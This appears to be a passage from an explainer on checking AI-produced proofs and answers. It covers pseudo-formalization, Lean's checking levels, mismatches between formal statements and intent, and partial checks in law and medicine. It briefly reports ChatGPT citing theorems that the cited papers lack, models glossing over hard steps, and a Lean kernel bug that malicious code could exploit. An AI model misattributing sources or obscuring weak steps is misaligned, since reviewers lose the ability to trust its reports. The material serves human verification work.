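A grader that reads a whole proof at once can lose track of exactly what an earlier step established. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues proposed pseudo-formalization, which breaks the proof into blocks that a model can check separately. Each block contains its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them, all in ordinary language. It also lists the other blocks it relies on. These dependencies cannot form a loop, because that would make the argument circular.

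1. A model rewrites the proof as blocks. It can then compare the rewrite with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each block on its own. It sees the premises and conclusions of the blocks that this one relies on and assumes they are correct, so it only has to decide whether the argument establishes the conclusion.
3. The model reviews all the objections and decides which ones matter. A user can set how strict it should be, for instance whether typos count.
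4. The whole process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it. More runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

For the bad tile solution, one block would have the premise "each tile is a square with half-foot sides" and the conclusion "each tile covers 0.5 square feet". The checker would receive only that inference, without the correct multiplications around it. In the Olympiad proof described earlier, the method placed the result about d and −d next to the step that misused it, and the checker found the error.

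The researchers tested the method on the 16 proofs from First Proof's second round, in which human referees had found 24 errors. Both the method and an ordinary grader used GPT-5.5, could search the web for cited results, and first checked whether the proof addressed the assigned problem.

| Method | Referees' errors found, one run | Objections that matched a referee's | Errors found, repeated runs |
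|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grader | 54% | 76% | Almost unchanged |
| Pseudo-formalization | 66% | 77% | 71% |

The test contains only 24 errors, so the difference in the first column is about three errors, and this test alone is weak evidence that the method is better. The method also did better on 100 research papers with 109 known errors that their authors later corrected. But with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both methods still missed roughly 40% of those errors after eight runs.

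This check also requires trusting the rewrite. If a model adds a missing argument while translating, the checker may approve a proof that the original text doesn't contain. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in this format from the start, much as prover-verifier training rewards solutions that a weaker model can check.

### Sources, programs and calculations

Readers can check some claims against sources that no model wrote. When a proof cites a theorem, they can open the cited paper to see whether the theorem is there, then compare its conditions with the case at hand to see whether it applies. ChatGPT's First Proof solutions attributed theorems to papers that don't contain them and applied real theorems where they don't hold.

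Running a program shows what it does, even if its comments are wrong, but only on the inputs tried. If a program fails on 5% of inputs, five random tests have a 77% chance of missing the fault, and it takes 90 tests to reduce that chance to 1%. Faults that occur only in unusual cases need tests aimed at those cases. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, faulty programs could pass the few tests that the evaluators wrote.

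Redoing a calculation has a similar weakness if the reader copies the model's setup. Entering 200 × 0.5 into a calculator gives 100, which appears to confirm the incorrect tile solution. The reader has to start from the problem, for example by working out the floor's length and width in feet.

### How Lean checks a proof

In mathematics, a proof assistant removes the need to judge the argument. In Lean, the most prominent one in recent AI mathematics, the theorem and its proof are both computer code, and every term has an exact definition. A program called the kernel checks that each inference follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. A phrase like "by a standard argument" cannot replace a missing step.

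The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking.

1. Blue check marks appear beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof. They appear even if the proof uses another theorem whose own proof is unfinished.
2. A command lists every axiom the theorem depends on. Unfinished proofs show up here as an extra axiom, alongside any assumption that the writer added. A complete proof should use only Lean's three standard axioms.
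3. A separate tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches code that added a theorem without the usual check.
4. For the strictest level, someone writes the theorem's statement in a separate "challenge" file. A tool called Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, then checks that it proves exactly that statement.

The manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit weaknesses in the software, so the last level is appropriate for them. The kernel can also have faults. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes a July update that fixed a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even with Comparator. A separately written checker didn't have that bug, so running more than one checker reduces the risk.

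#### Does the statement mean what it should?

No version of Lean can check whether a formal statement matches the question someone had in mind. Suppose a model defines the area of a tile as the length of its side, then states that 200 tiles with half-foot sides cover 100 square feet. Lean's kernel would accept the proof, because the statement is true under that definition. A person could see the error by reading the definition, but not from the check mark alone.

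Having a model do the translation doesn't solve this. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean and treating an error message as a sign that the student made a mistake. The paper notes that the translator may have made the mistake instead, and that a translation can run without errors and still mean something different. With GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, and a reference proof to consult, the system correctly translated 57% of individual steps but only 18% of correct proofs in full. The proofs concerned basic facts about whole numbers. Current models are much stronger, but the reader still has to compare the translation with the original.

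### What Lean covered in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges needed to travel between its two most distant corners, which is three for a cube. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, states the conjecture as the claim that a polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and flat sides always bounds the diameter. The disproof constructs polytopes whose diameters outgrow every polynomial.

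Nobody can check this counterexample the way they can check Alpöge's. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, a researcher in optimization, passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Huiberts hadn't looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. I think that is reasonable if someone who knows the field has read the formal definitions of a polytope and its diameter, which is far less work than refereeing the proof.

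OpenAI released another proof the same day, showing that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means that multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. The result includes an upper bound, which means that a method this fast exists, and a lower bound, which means that no method can be faster.

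People have checked the upper bound in the traditional way. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof and that other mathematicians extended the result. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result for specialists. The lower bound is harder to test because it concerns every possible algorithm, and its proof uses a long, new argument that relies on other new papers.

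The Lean proof covers the exponent. Maier read the challenge file and found it short and clear. It defines an algorithm as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one operation, and states that the exponent is 9/4. The paper's main theorem also allows division and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for every grid size. The Lean statement includes neither. Leaving out division matters little for the exponent, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that in most settings an algorithm can avoid division without changing the exponent. But anyone relying on the exact minimum would have to check the paper's argument. Maier adds that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none of them formalized, because of a sign error.

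A formal proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. In early December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that a space can have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere without being smoothly equivalent to it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists. The main paper uses a different mathematical tool to reach its conclusion, and the six papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many of these spaces. The Lean proof shows that the conjecture is false even if the papers contain mistakes, but it is not evidence for their other claims or for the main paper's reasoning.

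### Answers with no complete checker

Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what would make a theorem true. It can only partly check work in Koren's field, economic theory, because economists don't routinely formalize their models. Even a correct proof in that field may rest on assumptions that make it economically meaningless, which no calculation will show.

In law, medicine and policy, a reader can usually check only parts of an answer. Suppose a tenant receives an email on March 3 ending a lease, and a chatbot says the tenant can stay at least until April 2 because the law requires 30 days' written notice. The tenant can confirm the 30 days in the statute and count them on a calendar. It is harder to check whether an email counts as written notice, which may depend on the lease, earlier cases and how a judge reads them. If it doesn't count, the 30 days didn't start on March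 3, and the date calculation doesn't apply.

A doctor can recalculate a dose and look up a drug's interactions, but neither check settles whether the benefit is worth the risk for a particular patient. An official can verify the revenue figures in a proposal for a road toll but can only forecast how drivers will respond, and whether the toll is fair depends partly on values.

The parts of an explanation that are easy to check are often not the ones in doubt. Similarly, the models in First Proof explained routine steps at length and passed over the hard ones. It therefore helps to ask which claim would change the conclusion if false, and whether any check tested it. In the tenant's case, that claim is that an email counts as written notice. An explanation could set out the arguments on both sides, but the tenant would still need a lawyer's judgment or a court's decision.
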